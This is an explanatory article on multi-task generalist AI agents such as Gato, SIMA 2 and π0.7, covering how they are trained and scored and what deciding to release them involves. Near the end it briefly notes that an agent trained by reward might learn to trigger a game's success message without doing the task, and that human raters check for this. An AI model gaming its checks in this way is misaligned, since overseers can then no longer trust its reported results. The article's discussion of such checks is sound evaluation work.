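# Multi-task generalist AI agents and the decision to release them

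## What a multi-task generalist agent is

A multi-task generalist agent is a single trained neural network that performs many different tasks, often through many different bodies. The same network may press buttons in a video game, move a simulated figure, drive the joints of a robot arm and answer questions in text. Most machine-learning systems that act do only one job, such as playing chess or controlling a welding robot. It is harder for a developer to decide who may use a generalist agent than a single-purpose system, because anyone who gets the agent gets all of its skills, along with whatever it can learn from a little more training.

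### Basic terms

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into its next action. A thermostat has a simple policy of switching the heating on below 19 degrees. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the general form, in which the agent has a task g and a history h of everything it has observed and done so far. The policy, written π(a | h, g), assigns a probability to each action a that the agent could take next. Because the task is an input, a single policy can handle many tasks.

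A task is a goal to reach in some setting, such as making tea in a particular kitchen. In another kitchen, the goal is the same but the environment is different. Zhu distinguishes the goal from the environment. This matters whenever a developer reports that an agent handled something new, because either one could be new.

An embodiment is the body an agent controls, real or simulated, with its own sensors and actions. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof, 2025) compares agents with different embodiments in a grid world. One agent can go forward, turn left or turn right. Another can step onto any surrounding square but can turn only to the right. The two need different plans to reach the same blue ball, because one agent's plan may include moves the other can't make.

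Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are like the slider positions on a sound engineer's mixing desk. Anyone who copies the positions onto another desk of the same make gets the same sound and can then change it. Similarly, anyone with a model's weights can run the model and alter it.

A token is one unit in the sequence that a model reads or writes. In text it is usually a piece of a word, and in an image it can be a small square patch. A measurement becomes a token by being rounded to one of a limited set of values, as a bathroom scale rounds body weight. Once words, pictures and joint movements are all tokens, one network can process them in one sequence.

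Behaviour cloning means training a policy to copy recorded actions. A learner driver could do it by studying hours of footage of an instructor's hands, pedals and view of the road, and doing what the instructor did in each situation. In Zhu's notation, the training procedure adjusts the weights θ to maximise the sum of log π_θ(a | h, g) over all the recorded actions. This involves no reward and no trial and error, so nothing pushes the policy to do better than the person or program it copies. The instructor also never drifted towards the ditch, so the footage contains no example of steering back, and a small mistake by the learner can lead to a larger one.

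Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of new data. In *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the robotics start-up Generalist AI reports that ten steps of fine-tuning on five minutes of data per task gave its model an average success rate of 83% on short manipulation tasks. When the model instead received only 3 to 12 seconds of demonstration as input, with its weights unchanged, the rate was 59%. This second method, called in-context learning, requires no access to the weights. Both methods can give an agent skills that its developer never tested.

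### One architecture or one set of weights

A generalist agent uses a single set of weights, trained on all its tasks together, to perform every one of them. People also call a system "general" when it uses one architecture (the layout of the network) and one training recipe for every task but is trained afresh on each. Such a system has a separate set of weights for each task, so it is not a generalist agent.

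*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), sorts game-playing systems along this line. DreamerV3, which learns by trial and error from rewards, uses one training configuration on more than 150 tasks but learns a separate policy for each. Someone who obtains one of these policies therefore gets a system that plays only one game. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, also has to learn each game from scratch.

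Gato is the standard example of the other approach. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained it on 604 distinct tasks (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, *A Generalist Agent*, 2022). The same weights play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and the context it receives determines whether its next token stands for a word piece, a button press or the torque at a joint. Some of its skills were weak, and its conversation, for instance, was often superficial or wrong. In its public announcement of 12 May 2022, the laboratory presented the research but offered neither a service nor a download (Google DeepMind, *A Generalist Agent*, 2022).

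Shared weights do not prove that learning one task has helped with another, since a large network could hold hundreds of unrelated skills. Luo and colleagues therefore treat success in an unseen game as a separate test. There is also no agreed number or variety of tasks that makes an agent a generalist. Hoepner and colleagues note that most "general" agents still belong to one domain, such as robotic manipulation or web browsing. It is therefore useful to ask a developer which tasks a single set of weights performed.

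### Three kinds in use by late 2026

Developers now build generalist agents in three main ways. The difference lies in what the network has learned before it learns to act.

Some developers take a network with random weights and train it as a sequence model on recorded behaviour, as DeepMind did with Gato, which learned from text and images at the same time. The approach continues in robotics, where Generalist AI trained GEN-1, the predecessor of GEN-1.5, from scratch on half a million hours of real-world data. The closest example in games is NitroGen, which Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (*NitroGen*, 2026) trained by behaviour cloning on 40,000 hours of public gameplay video from more than 1,000 games. Ordinary video does not record which buttons the player pressed, so they collected clips in which players displayed their gamepad on screen, and extracted the button presses from the picture.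 NitroGen was not trained entirely from scratch, because its designers used an existing image encoder, SigLIP 2.

Training from scratch takes a great deal of computation, which Hoepner and colleagues describe as a bottleneck, and robot recordings are far scarcer than text or photographs. Developers of vision-language-action models (VLAs) therefore start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text, and train it to output actions. Starting from a pretrained model is now more common among generalist robot policies than training from scratch, according to *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The model described in that paper, from the company Physical Intelligence, has the usual design. A vision-language model with about 4 billion weights processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network of 860 million weights, the "action expert", draws on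 the larger model's internal activity to produce a short run of movements, and then the cycle repeats. The pretrained part contributes knowledge of what a fridge or a T-shirt looks like, and training on robot recordings connects that knowledge to movement. One set of weights controls several different robots. Google DeepMind has also adopted this approach since Gato. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced its newest VLA on 10 November 2026.

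"VLA" describes how a model is built, though, and doesn't guarantee that the model can do many tasks. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attached an action network to a vision-language model of 552 billion weights, which was frozen, meaning that training did not change it. The action network was trained separately for each benchmark, or standard set of test tasks. The resulting robot policies share the frozen model, but each has its own action network to move the arm, so the results come from a family of related specialists as much as from one generalist.

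The third way is to let a language model operate a computer. The agent receives screenshots or text from a program and returns keystrokes, mouse movements or commands to other software. Cradle, one of the systems in the survey by Luo and colleagues, uses this interface for both games and ordinary applications. According to Zhu, a model trained mainly to continue text can act because text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, and because once observations and actions are themselves tokens, predicting the next token includes predicting the next action. Developers then use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the model better at using tools and solving problems in several steps.

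The boundaries between these kinds have started to blur. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and in the autumn of 2026 several teams connected it to robots without changing its weights. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the model matched or beat the best published result on most of twelve benchmarks. The conditions were generous, since the model could study any available demonstrations beforehand and write itself notes and code. On eight real robot configurations, it did well at picking things up from a table but had difficulty with soft objects, precise contact and long jobs. World-action models, a related family, learn to predict what the camera will show next as well as what to do. An assessor should not infer what an agent can control from its label, because a model sold for office work may also be able to move a robot arm.

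### Publishing, deploying and releasing weights

"Releasing" a model can refer to three separate acts, and a developer can do any one of them without the others. Anyone deciding about access needs to distinguish them, but in ordinary speech a company "releases" a model when anything about it becomes public.

A published paper describes how an agent works and how well it performed. That may be enough for a well-funded group to build something similar, but it does not give readers the agent itself. DeepMind published a paper on Gato but did not release the weights. Reed and colleagues wrote that they were not deploying Gato to any users and so expected no immediate effect on society, and that tools for mitigating the harms of generalist agents needed more research before anyone deployed such agents. These statements are about deployment and do not explain why DeepMind kept the weights, so any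 account of its motive is an inference.

Deploying a service lets people use the agent while the developer keeps it. The user sends an observation or a request and receives an answer or an action. The teams that put GPT-6 Astra on robots used it this way, at a cost of roughly a dollar per million tokens. A developer that runs a service can log what users do, refuse some requests and shut the service down.

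Releasing an agent's weights gives recipients the agent itself. Magne and colleagues released NitroGen's weights along with its dataset and tests, and did not have to run a service. Recipients can also modify how a released model works. For ScaleVLA, Yu and colleagues ran the weights of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, on their own chips. They stopped the computation halfway through, before the model had produced any text, and fed its internal numbers into their new action network. Customers of a service that returns only finished text could not have done this. But recipients can also use the weights in ways the developer would have refused, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. There are also intermediate arrangements, such as early access for chosen partners.

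### Proof of concept

Reed and colleagues placed Gato and similar agents at the "proof-of-concept stage". A proof of concept shows that something can be done, without showing that it is reliable enough to use, and the gap between the two can be very wide. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a walking robot in simulation. A 30-second run took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or more than two and a half hours of waiting. It worked only because the simulator paused the physics during every call, whereas a real robot would have fallen over.

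Reliability is the other half of the gap. The Robot Report, a trade news site, reported a warning from GEN-1's maker that some tasks need success rates above 99% before a robot is useful in real settings. A robot that folds 500 shirts in a shift would fail on five of them at a 99% success rate, and on 85 at the 83% achieved by the fine-tuned GEN-1.5, which was a striking research result. Even a proof-of-concept agent may be unsafe to release, because an agent too unreliable for a factory can still be good enough for someone who only needs it to work once, or who has the weights and the time to improve it.

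### What a release decision has to answer

Anyone deciding whether to release a generalist agent needs answers to these questions. The early questions are about what the agent is and what it can do, and the later ones depend on those answers.

1. What did the developer train the agent on, and how does one network cope with so many tasks and bodies?
2. How well does it perform the tasks it was trained for, compared with a specialist in each?
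3. What happens when the task, the world or the robot is new?
4. What would a larger version add, and what would it cost to run?
5. Which harms has anyone tested for, and how?
6. When have developers held models back on safety grounds, and what part do governments play?
7. Who should get access, and to what: the paper, a service or the weights?
8. If the developer withholds the agent, how soon could others rebuild it from published work?

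## Training one network for many tasks and bodies

DeepMind had examples of almost everything it wanted Gato to do, including recordings of specialist programs playing Atari games and a robot arm stacking blocks, as well as web pages and captioned photographs. It turned all of this data into sequences of tokens and trained one transformer to continue them, much as one trains a language model. Later developers have kept the shared network but replaced most of the other steps. Each method has its own typical failures, so an assessor who knows how an agent was built knows which failures to look for.

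### From raw data to tokens

Reed and colleagues converted each kind of data in its own way.

| Data | Conversion | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Split into word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000 | 0 to 31,999 |
| Images | Cut into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, in reading order | None (the pixel values go in directly) |
| Button presses and other discrete values | Kept as whole numbers | 0 to 1,023 |
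| Joint readings, torques and other continuous values | Squeezed into the range −1 to 1, then rounded to one of 1,024 levels | 32,000 to 33,023 |

The token ranges for text and button presses overlap, so token 7 may be a word piece or a button, and only the rest of the sequence shows which.

Continuous readings need the most care because they vary so much in size. Gato's designers squeezed them with a formula from audio processing, called mu-law:

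F(x) = sgn(x) · log(|x|μ + 1) / log(Mμ + 1), with μ = 100 and M = 256

Here sgn(x) is the sign of x. For a joint reading of 1.5, the formula gives log(151) / log(25,601), or about 0.4943. The range from −1 to 1 is divided into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 0. Since (0.4943 + 1) / 2 × 1,024 is about 765.1, the reading falls in bin 765. Adding 32,000, to avoid overlap with the text tokens, gives token 32765.

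Because of this rounding, the network can't distinguish between readings from about 1.498 to 1.528, which all become the same token. The bins are much narrower near zero (about 0.0002) and much wider for large readings (about 4 units at a reading of 200). Actions skip the mu-law step because they already lie between −1 and 1 in all of Gato's environments. Their bins are all about 0.002 wide.

The network then turns each token into a list of 2,048 numbers. It looks up the lists for words, buttons and readings in a learned table, and computes the lists for image squares with a small image-processing network. It also adds a marker for each image square's position in the picture, or each reading's position in the observation. All the data now has the same form, and the same 24 layers process it for every task.

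### One sequence for every body

Each timestep begins with the observation, which consists of any text, then the image squares, then the other readings. Next come a separator token and the action. The timesteps of an episode (one attempt at a task) are in chronological order. If each timestep has k text tokens, m image squares, n readings and A action tokens, then T timesteps take up T(k + m + n + 1 + A) tokens.

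A different body changes the numbers of sensor and action tokens but not the network. One of Gato's datasets covers 38 simulated walkers, hoppers and humanoids, with various limbs missing, so the numbers of sensors and joints vary. When the agent runs, the environment specifies how many numbers make up an action. The network produces that many tokens, and the software converts them back into torques or button presses.

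The sequences soon get long. Reed and colleagues list 15,700 episodes for the real block-stacking robot, with about 980 million tokens in total, or roughly 62,400 per episode. Each episode has 400 timesteps, so one timestep takes about 156 tokens. Most of these come from the two cameras, whose 128 × 128 pixel images are each divided into 64 squares. Gato's context, the amount of the sequence it can use at once, is 1,024 tokens, which is fewer than seven timesteps. At 20 timesteps per second, that covers about a third of a second, so Gato can't take into account anything the robot tried before then.

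For the physical robot, the designers cut the context further, to a length of 1, presumably one timestep, so the network could respond in time. They also had it produce all parts of an action in one pass. In other tasks, it produces the parts one after another and can fit each part to the previous one.

### What the network learns to predict

In training, the network predicts each token from the tokens before it, but only some of the predictions count. For a batch B of sequences, the training procedure minimises this loss:

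L(θ, B) = − Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) · log p_θ(s_l^(b) | s_1^(b), …, s_(l−1)^(b))

The symbol s_l^(b) stands for token l of sequence b, and p_θ is the probability that the network, with weights θ, assigned to the token that came next. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.9 adds 0.11. The mask m(b, l) is 1 for text and recorded actions and 0 for everything else, so errors in predicting camera images and sensor readings don't add to the loss.

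Gato is trained by behaviour cloning in the form of next-token prediction. An action of the stacking robot has five parts, four for movement and one for the gripper. Each part takes one token, so only about 5 of the 156 tokens in a timestep count towards the loss. Gato is therefore trained to predict the expert's next action, but not directly to predict what would happen next. Reed and colleagues mentioned predicting images as a possible direction for later work, and it has since become the basis of a family of agents.

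### Which recordings to copy

A network that copies recordings will copy bad play too. Most of Gato's game and simulation data came from specialist programs that DeepMind recorded while they were still learning, and they played poorly in early episodes. Reed and colleagues found it effective to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert return, which they defined as the specialist's best average score over a run of 1,000 consecutive episodes, or a tenth of the data if that was fewer. For the physical robot, they kept only episodes that ended with a successful stack.

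The filter probably removed most episodes in some domains. DeepMind recorded about 20,000 episodes for each Atari game, but the table of training data lists about 1,240 per game, which suggests that more than 90% were dropped. Many of those must have been worthless, but poor episodes may also include recoveries from bad positions. A tester can see the effect of leaving these out by pushing the agent off its usual path and watching whether it recovers.

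Control data made up 85.3% of the roughly 524 billion tokens the network processed in training, and text and images made up the rest. The designers did not sample the datasets in proportion to their size. The published proportions imply that the network went through its small set of standard Atari recordings about 40 times but covered only about 2% of the largest dataset, which consists of simulated bodies with randomly altered joints and masses. Heavy repetition makes memorisation more likely, so an assessor should ask for the proportions of the mixture along with the list of tasks.

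### Prompting with a demonstration

Many of Gato's tasks look alike at the start. The same simulated arm may have to open a drawer or press a button, and Gato receives no task number to distinguish them. The designers therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with a piece of another episode in which the same specialist agent did the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of an episode, where the goal is often visible, and half from a random point. When they ran the trained agent, they prompted it with the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration.

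A prompt of this kind identifies the task but does little to teach it. In tasks with camera images, only a short piece of the demonstration fits into the context. Reed and colleagues tried several ways of building the prompt and got very similar performance from all of them. In early tests on new environments, adding a demonstration did not significantly improve performance. On the physical robot, the context held only one timestep, so there was no room for a demonstration. The robot didn't need one, because every robot recording in the main training set showed the same job, stacking the red block on the blue one. Learning from prompts has improved since 2022, and Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 can pick up a short task from a few seconds of demonstration.

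### Self-delusion

Prompts also guard against a fault of sequence models that arises because the agent predicts its next action from a sequence that includes its own earlier actions. Reed and colleagues, following earlier work by Pedro Ortega and others, call this fault "self-delusion".

Suppose a kitchen robot is trained on recordings of experts, half making tea and half making coffee, all from the same starting position. The expert reaches for the coffee tin first in 90% of the coffee recordings and 5% of the tea recordings. If an expert reaches for the tin first, the probability that they are making coffee is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. Now the trained robot starts without an instruction, picks its first movement partly at random and reaches for the tin. This movement carries no information about what the user wants, so tea and coffee should remain equally likely. But the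 network has learned only from experts who knew their task, and it can't distinguish its own guess from an expert's action. Its predictions shift towards coffee, and each further step in making coffee strengthens that shift.

As a result, the agent performs the wrong task competently, which is easy to mistake for a lack of skill if one looks only at the score. Repeated runs from the same starting position reveal the problem, because the agent completes one task in some runs and another in the rest. A successful demonstration in the prompt shows the agent which task to do before it acts. Reed and colleagues also mention a remedy they did not try, in which an expert gives instant feedback on the agent's own actions during training.

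Video-game recordings have a related problem. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is an agent that plays 3D games by watching the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. For part of its training data, people played freely and afterwards described what they had done (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*), so the descriptions could not have caused the actions. The team therefore also had people play in pairs, with a "Setter" giving live instructions to a "Solver" at the controls, so that each instruction came before the behaviour it was supposed to produce.

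### Starting from a pretrained model

The main argument for starting from a pretrained model is that the agent can use what the model already knows. SIMA 1 learned language from scratch and understood instructions only within the vocabulary of its annotated gameplay. Its successor, SIMA 2, started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model in Google's general-purpose Gemini family. SIMA 2 could follow instructions in French or Mandarin, although all its gameplay data was in English, and it understood that a house "colored like a ripe tomato" is red.

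Without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the test tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. The team concluded that training on language and images alone does not produce skilled action. GPT-6 Astra's results on robots in autumn 2026 suggest that this conclusion no longer holds for the strongest models.

Further training on actions can damage the base model's existing abilities, because learning keyboard and mouse movements changes the same weights that store its knowledge of subjects like chemistry. SIMA Team cited earlier work in which vision-language-action models trained only on action data lost the ability to hold a conversation. To counter this, they mixed the gameplay data with some of Gemini's original, non-game training data, and found the mixture crucial.

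SIMA 2 still lost some of the original model's ability. After the first stage of training, in which it copied examples, it scored 4.0% lower than the original model on a coding test, 25.5% lower on competition mathematics and 16.3% lower on a hard science test, each as a share of the original score. After a second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the losses were 8.4%, 15.4% and 19.5%. SIMA Team called this a "minor regression", which is fair for coding but understates the loss in science. Game scores don't reveal such losses, so finding them requires running the base model's old tests again on the finished agent. A base model has also learned to refuse harmful requests, so an assessor has the same reason to measure refusals before and after training.

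Freezing the base model, as Yu and colleagues did in ScaleVLA, prevents forgetting altogether, but all learning about movement must then take place in the added network.

The second stage also addresses the learner driver's problem of never having seen anyone recover from a mistake. SIMA 2 attempted tasks in its training games and received a reward when a program verified success, so it experienced the consequences of its own mistakes. This method requires a way to check success on every task. It is easy to write a program that confirms the player has wood in their inventory, but much harder to write one that judges whether a room is tidy.

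### Writing actions as text

Gato's network uses special token numbers for joint movements. SIMA 2 instead writes its actions as text in a fixed format, which keeps its output in the form the base model already produces. Ordinary software then parses the text into presses of any of 96 keys, mouse clicks, and mouse movements in steps. Speech, reasoning and action share one stream, so the agent can note that the red house must be the target, tell the user it is on its way, and press a key.

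The method also simplifies the problem of controlling many bodies. The agent uses the same keyboard and mouse actions in every game that accepts them, whether its character is an astronaut or a goat, so a new game needs no new action format. A robot hand with 22 joints is harder to fit to that interface.

When a model writes its actions as text, the software cannot carry them out if the text does not fit the required format. The untuned Gemini models needed considerable work on their prompts before they produced usable commands. If an agent stands still during a run, the cause may therefore be a formatting failure, which will be visible in the raw output. Precision is a harder problem, and SIMA Team listed exact low-level control through keyboard and mouse among the agent's open difficulties. Text is also slow for machines with many joints, since every number takes at least one token.

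The reasoning that SIMA 2 writes out may help it act well, as in the case of the red house, but it is weaker evidence of why the agent did something. Human players don't record their thoughts, so the team had Gemini Pro add suitable reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good recordings, called "bridge data". The agent thus learned to produce reasons that another model had composed for actions a person had already taken.

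### Generating movements by flow matching

Physical Intelligence's π models produce movements as continuous numbers rather than as bins or text. The action expert, the smaller network described earlier for π0.7, uses a method called flow matching to generate a whole chunk of upcoming movements at once, gradually turning random noise into plausible movements.

In training, the procedure takes a recorded chunk A and a chunk ε of the same size that contains only random numbers. It blends them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

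A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise and at τ = 1 it is the recording. A straight path from one to the other has the constant velocity A − ε. The network v_θ receives the blend, the value of τ and the current observation o, and training minimises the squared error of its estimate of that velocity:

‖v_θ(A_τ, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

When the robot runs, there is no recording to use as a target, so the action expert starts from fresh noise and moves it in small steps along the velocity that the network estimates. For a single number, if the noise is −0.2 and a suitable action is 0.6, the velocity is 0.8, and ten steps of 0.08 turn the noise into the action.

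Flow matching helps when there are two good ways to do something. If the robot passes a cup on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half, a network trained to output one best movement will average the two and hit the cup. With flow matching, the starting noise determines which side the robot takes, and the whole chunk of movements can follow that path. Gato's shortcut on the physical robot could fail in a similar way, because it picked each part of an action independently and could combine parts of different plans. Flow matching also takes fewer steps. Gato's format would need 350 tokens, generated one after another, for 50 movements of a seven-joint arm, whereas flow matching refines all 350 numbers together in a handful of passes.

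When a robot executes a chunk, it carries out movements that it planned before the latest camera image. If someone moves the cup halfway through, the hand closes where the cup was. Shorter chunks reduce this delay but require more computation. Two neighbouring chunks may also follow different plans, which makes the robot jerk where they meet. A tester can provoke both faults by moving objects during the task. Flow matching also makes the model's uncertainty harder to detect. A model that outputs tokens gives a probability for each option, so a tester can see when options are nearly tied. With a flow model, the tester has to generate several chunks from the same observation and measure how much they differ.

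### Pairing a reasoning model with an action model

A large model is better at planning but too slow to control a moving arm, so Google's robotics models divide the work. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that takes the user's request, observes the room and works out the steps. It then directs the action model, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, and tracks progress until the job is done. Such jobs can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The action model turns each step into motion. Version 2.5 can control anything from a tabletop robot to a full humanoid, including the humanoid's balance, according to Google DeepMind's product page.

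凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a car-factory trial in which a humanoid robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the ER model, which does the reasoning, kept track of the workflow. Picking up a bracket takes seconds and looks much the same each time, but knowing which one comes next requires a memory of everything so far, which a short context like Gato's can't hold.

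The SIMA Team tried the same division between a reasoning model and an action model in games. At intervals, Gemini Pro processed the recent video, gave SIMA 2 its next instruction in plain language and wrote a summary to use as input the next time. Developers can switch to a better reasoning model without retraining the action model, and the instructions form a log that people can read.

Verbal instructions, however, leave out some of what the robot needs to know to move correctly. "Pick up the mug" doesn't mention that the handle is hot. The planner may also give an instruction that the action model can't carry out, or classify a failed step as finished, so that the robot goes on to "place the mug on the shelf" with an empty hand. The planner therefore needs to judge progress accurately. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy at finding when a given event happens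 in a video, which is roughly one error in eleven attempts. To find out which model caused a failure, a tester needs both the log of instructions and the video of the robot, because the success rate only measures how the two models perform together.

The roles of the planner and the action model can also overlap. Google DeepMind (2025) described how the action model in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 could itself break a long task into shorter segments. That model also transferred motions learned on one robot to another without special training for the new body. Because such a pair has two sets of weights, only the action model is a generalist agent in the strict sense. A release decision still has to consider both models, because a recipient could connect the action model to a different planner.

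### Building control on video prediction

Gato's training ignored errors in predicting what the camera would see next, whereas world-action models are built on that prediction. One such model is Praxis-1, from the video-generation company Runway. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that predicts video and actions together. It is a diffusion model, so it produces its output by removing noise step by step, much as in flow matching. It is also a "mixture of experts", which uses only some parts of the network for any given input.

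Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) supports this design by arguing that robot recordings are too scarce and expensive for training a generalist policy, while video is practically unlimited. A video of someone clearing a table shows how plates slide and cups tip over, but it contains no joint torques, so a robot can't copy the actions directly. A model that has learned to predict such motion needs robot data mainly to connect its predictions to a particular machine's motors. Runway also found that the results of robot policies simulated in its video model had a correlation of 0.95 with their real-world results, which suggests that such a model can capture much of the relevant physics.

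There is less direct evidence for better control. *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, reports the only experiment with numbers in Runway's September announcement. Runway increased the pretraining video from 10 hours to 1,000, fine-tuned the model each time and measured how far from the target the robot put an object down. The error fell from about 18 centimetres to about 16, which is still large enough that the robot will often miss the box. The more useful finding is that the source of the video hardly mattered. At 1,000 hours, the error was 16.1 centimetres with web video and 16.0 with video of remote-controlled robots, a difference within the margin of error. If that holds at larger scale, web video is as good for pretraining as robot video, and cheaper.

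A video model can predict a future that looks plausible but is wrong. O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, considers it an open question whether models of this type still work when unexpected contact physics breaks the visual prediction. Contact is a likely weak point because much of it is invisible. Two video frames of a gripper around a bottle can look identical even if the grip is firm in one and the bottle is about to slip in the other. The model may then predict that the bottle will rise with the hand, and produce arm movements to match, while the real bottle stays on the table. Anyone with access to the predicted frames can catch the error by comparing them with the camera's recording. Gato can't be checked this way because it doesn't generate predicted frames.

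## Scoring the agent on the tasks it was trained for

The most basic test of an agent is to run it on the tasks in its training data. A chess program needs only one number, but a generalist produces hundreds of results in different units, such as game points, walking speeds and stacked blocks, which its developer has to condense into a headline result. Gato's was more than half the expert's score on over 450 of 604 tasks. To judge a claim like this, readers need to know what the score measures, which tasks are counted and how many runs each result is based on.

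### The expert-normalised score

Reed and colleagues put every simulated control task on a common scale, on which 0% is random play and 100% is the specialist for that task. If the agent averages x points, a random player r and the specialist e, the expert-normalised score is:

S = 100 × (x − r) / (e − r)

Suppose that in a mining game, random key presses collect 200 pieces of ore on average, the specialist collects 1,200 and the generalist collects 900. The generalist collects 700 more than random play and the specialist collects 1,000 more, so the generalist scores 700 / 1,000, or 70%. An agent that does worse than random play gets a negative score, and one that beats the specialist gets more than 100%.

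An agent can score 70% without succeeding 70% of the time. The agent in the example could average 900 pieces by collecting 900 in every run, or by matching the specialist in 70% of runs and doing no better than chance in the rest. The difference hardly matters in a game, but a robot that carries glasses perfectly on most trips and drops them on the others is much less useful than one that is always a little slow.

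The score also depends on how good the specialist is. In BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows written instructions, the recordings came from a built-in bot that uses extra information to find optimal solutions, so 100% is a high bar. In DM Lab, a collection of first-person 3D levels, DeepMind trained one program on 18 levels, then recorded it on those and on 237 others it had not trained on. Gato's 91.4% average in DM Lab is relative to that program's scores, so an assessor should ask for the raw scores as well.

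### What the 604 tasks are

The paper's table of training data lists 596 control tasks and eight collections of text and images, for a total of 604. The eight presumably can't be among the 450, since a collection of captioned photographs, for example, has no expert score. The published scores by domain also leave out four control datasets, including the one for the real robot, and cover 542 tasks. The 450 tasks are 75% of the 604 and 83% of the 542.

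The mix of tasks matters more to Gato's overall score than the choice of denominator. DM Lab accounts for 254 of the control tasks (43%) and is one of Gato's best domains.

| Domain | What the agent does | Tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows instructions in a grid world | 46 | 93.2% |
| DM Lab | Navigates 3D levels | 254 | 91.4% |
| Meta-World | Moves objects with a simulated arm | 45 | 87.0% |
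| DM Manipulation Playground | Handles objects with another simulated arm | 4 | 83.8% |
| Sokoban | Pushes boxes in a puzzle | 1 | 68.0% |
| DM Control Suite | Moves simulated bodies, using physical readings | 30 | 63.6% |
| Modular RL | Moves walkers with missing limbs | 38 | 62.9% |
| Procgen | Plays games with generated levels | 16 | 60.8% |
| Block stacking, simulated | Stacks red on blue | 1 | 58.0% |
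| Atari, extended set | Plays further Atari games | 28 | 57.8% |
| Atari | Plays the standard games | 51 | 30.9% |
| DM Control Suite, pixels | Moves simulated bodies, using images | 28 | 26.3% |

If every task in this table counts equally, the average is about 76%, but it falls to 62% without the 254 DM Lab levels. If every domain counts equally, the average is 65%, but the single Sokoban puzzle then has as much weight as all those levels, and the Control Suite counts twice because DeepMind recorded it in two forms. Reed and colleagues averaged by domain when they compared models of different sizes. The full table is more useful than any of these averages. It shows, for example, that Gato was much worse at controlling simulated bodies from images than from physical readings, which matters to anyone planning to use such an agent on a robot with cameras.

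Many of the DM Lab tasks also allow memorisation. The 18 original levels generate a new map for every episode, but each of the other 237 keeps almost the same map and mainly varies details like wall colour and lighting, so an agent can do well by learning a route. These 237 levels do differ from one another, because their designers made them to test different skills, such as climbing stairs or using particular tools.

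The number of tasks an agent passes depends heavily on the passing threshold. In Meta-World, Gato scored above 50% on 44 of 45 tasks, above 80% on 35 and above 90% on only 3, so a developer could truthfully report a pass rate of 98% or 7% from the same runs.

### Atari and the cost of sharing a network

Reed and colleagues also compared Gato with people on Atari. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 games and more than doubled it in 11. Gato could do this while averaging only 30.9% on the expert scale because many of the specialist programs play Atari far better than people do.

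The team trained a network of the same size on Atari alone to find out what Gato lost by also learning other tasks. The Atari-only network beat the average human in 44 of the 51 standard games. In the other seven, the specialists that supplied the recordings were below human level, so the network reached human level wherever its data contained superhuman play. The recordings and the size of the network were therefore enough for 44 games, and Gato's shortfall of 21 games must come from sharing the network and its training with other tasks. Reed and colleagues suggested that a larger network, or training with rewards, might close the gap.

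Sharing one network across tasks does not always lower scores this much. On BossLevel, the hardest BabyAI task, Gato scored 75%. Two published systems scored 77% and 90%, but they had trained on this task alone, with a million demonstrations, while DeepMind had collected only 100,000 episodes for each level. An assessor can ask a developer for the same kind of control experiment, training a network of equal size on one domain only. Without it, a weak score could be due to poor data, a small network or interference between tasks.

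### SIMA 2 against human players

SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in its training games, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). By these figures, SIMA 2 closed about 85% of the gap between SIMA 1 and human players. The human score, however, depends on who played and under what conditions.

SIMA Team noted in their announcement that the 31% comes from a new and much harder set of tests, so it does not show that SIMA 1 got worse after publication. The comparison may still favour SIMA 2 slightly, because one of the ten training environments, Space Engineers, was new to the project and SIMA 1 may not have been trained on it.

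The SIMA Team judged success in three ways. Research environments expose their internal state, so a program can check whether the agent has, for example, lifted a cube. Commercial games don't expose theirs, so for many tasks the team used software that reads messages on the screen. For tasks that neither method could judge, five people independently rated each video. The team also made the automatic checks stricter than before. On some tasks a message had to stay on the screen for several seconds, and on others the agent could take only a limited number of actions after finishing, which shows whether it recognises that it has finished.

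Both people and programs scored SIMA 2. Its reinforcement learning rewarded it for passing automatic checks, and an agent trained this way may learn to trigger the right message without doing the task. The human raters would catch that. Their scores showed about the same improvement over SIMA 1 as the programs' scores, which makes the result more credible.

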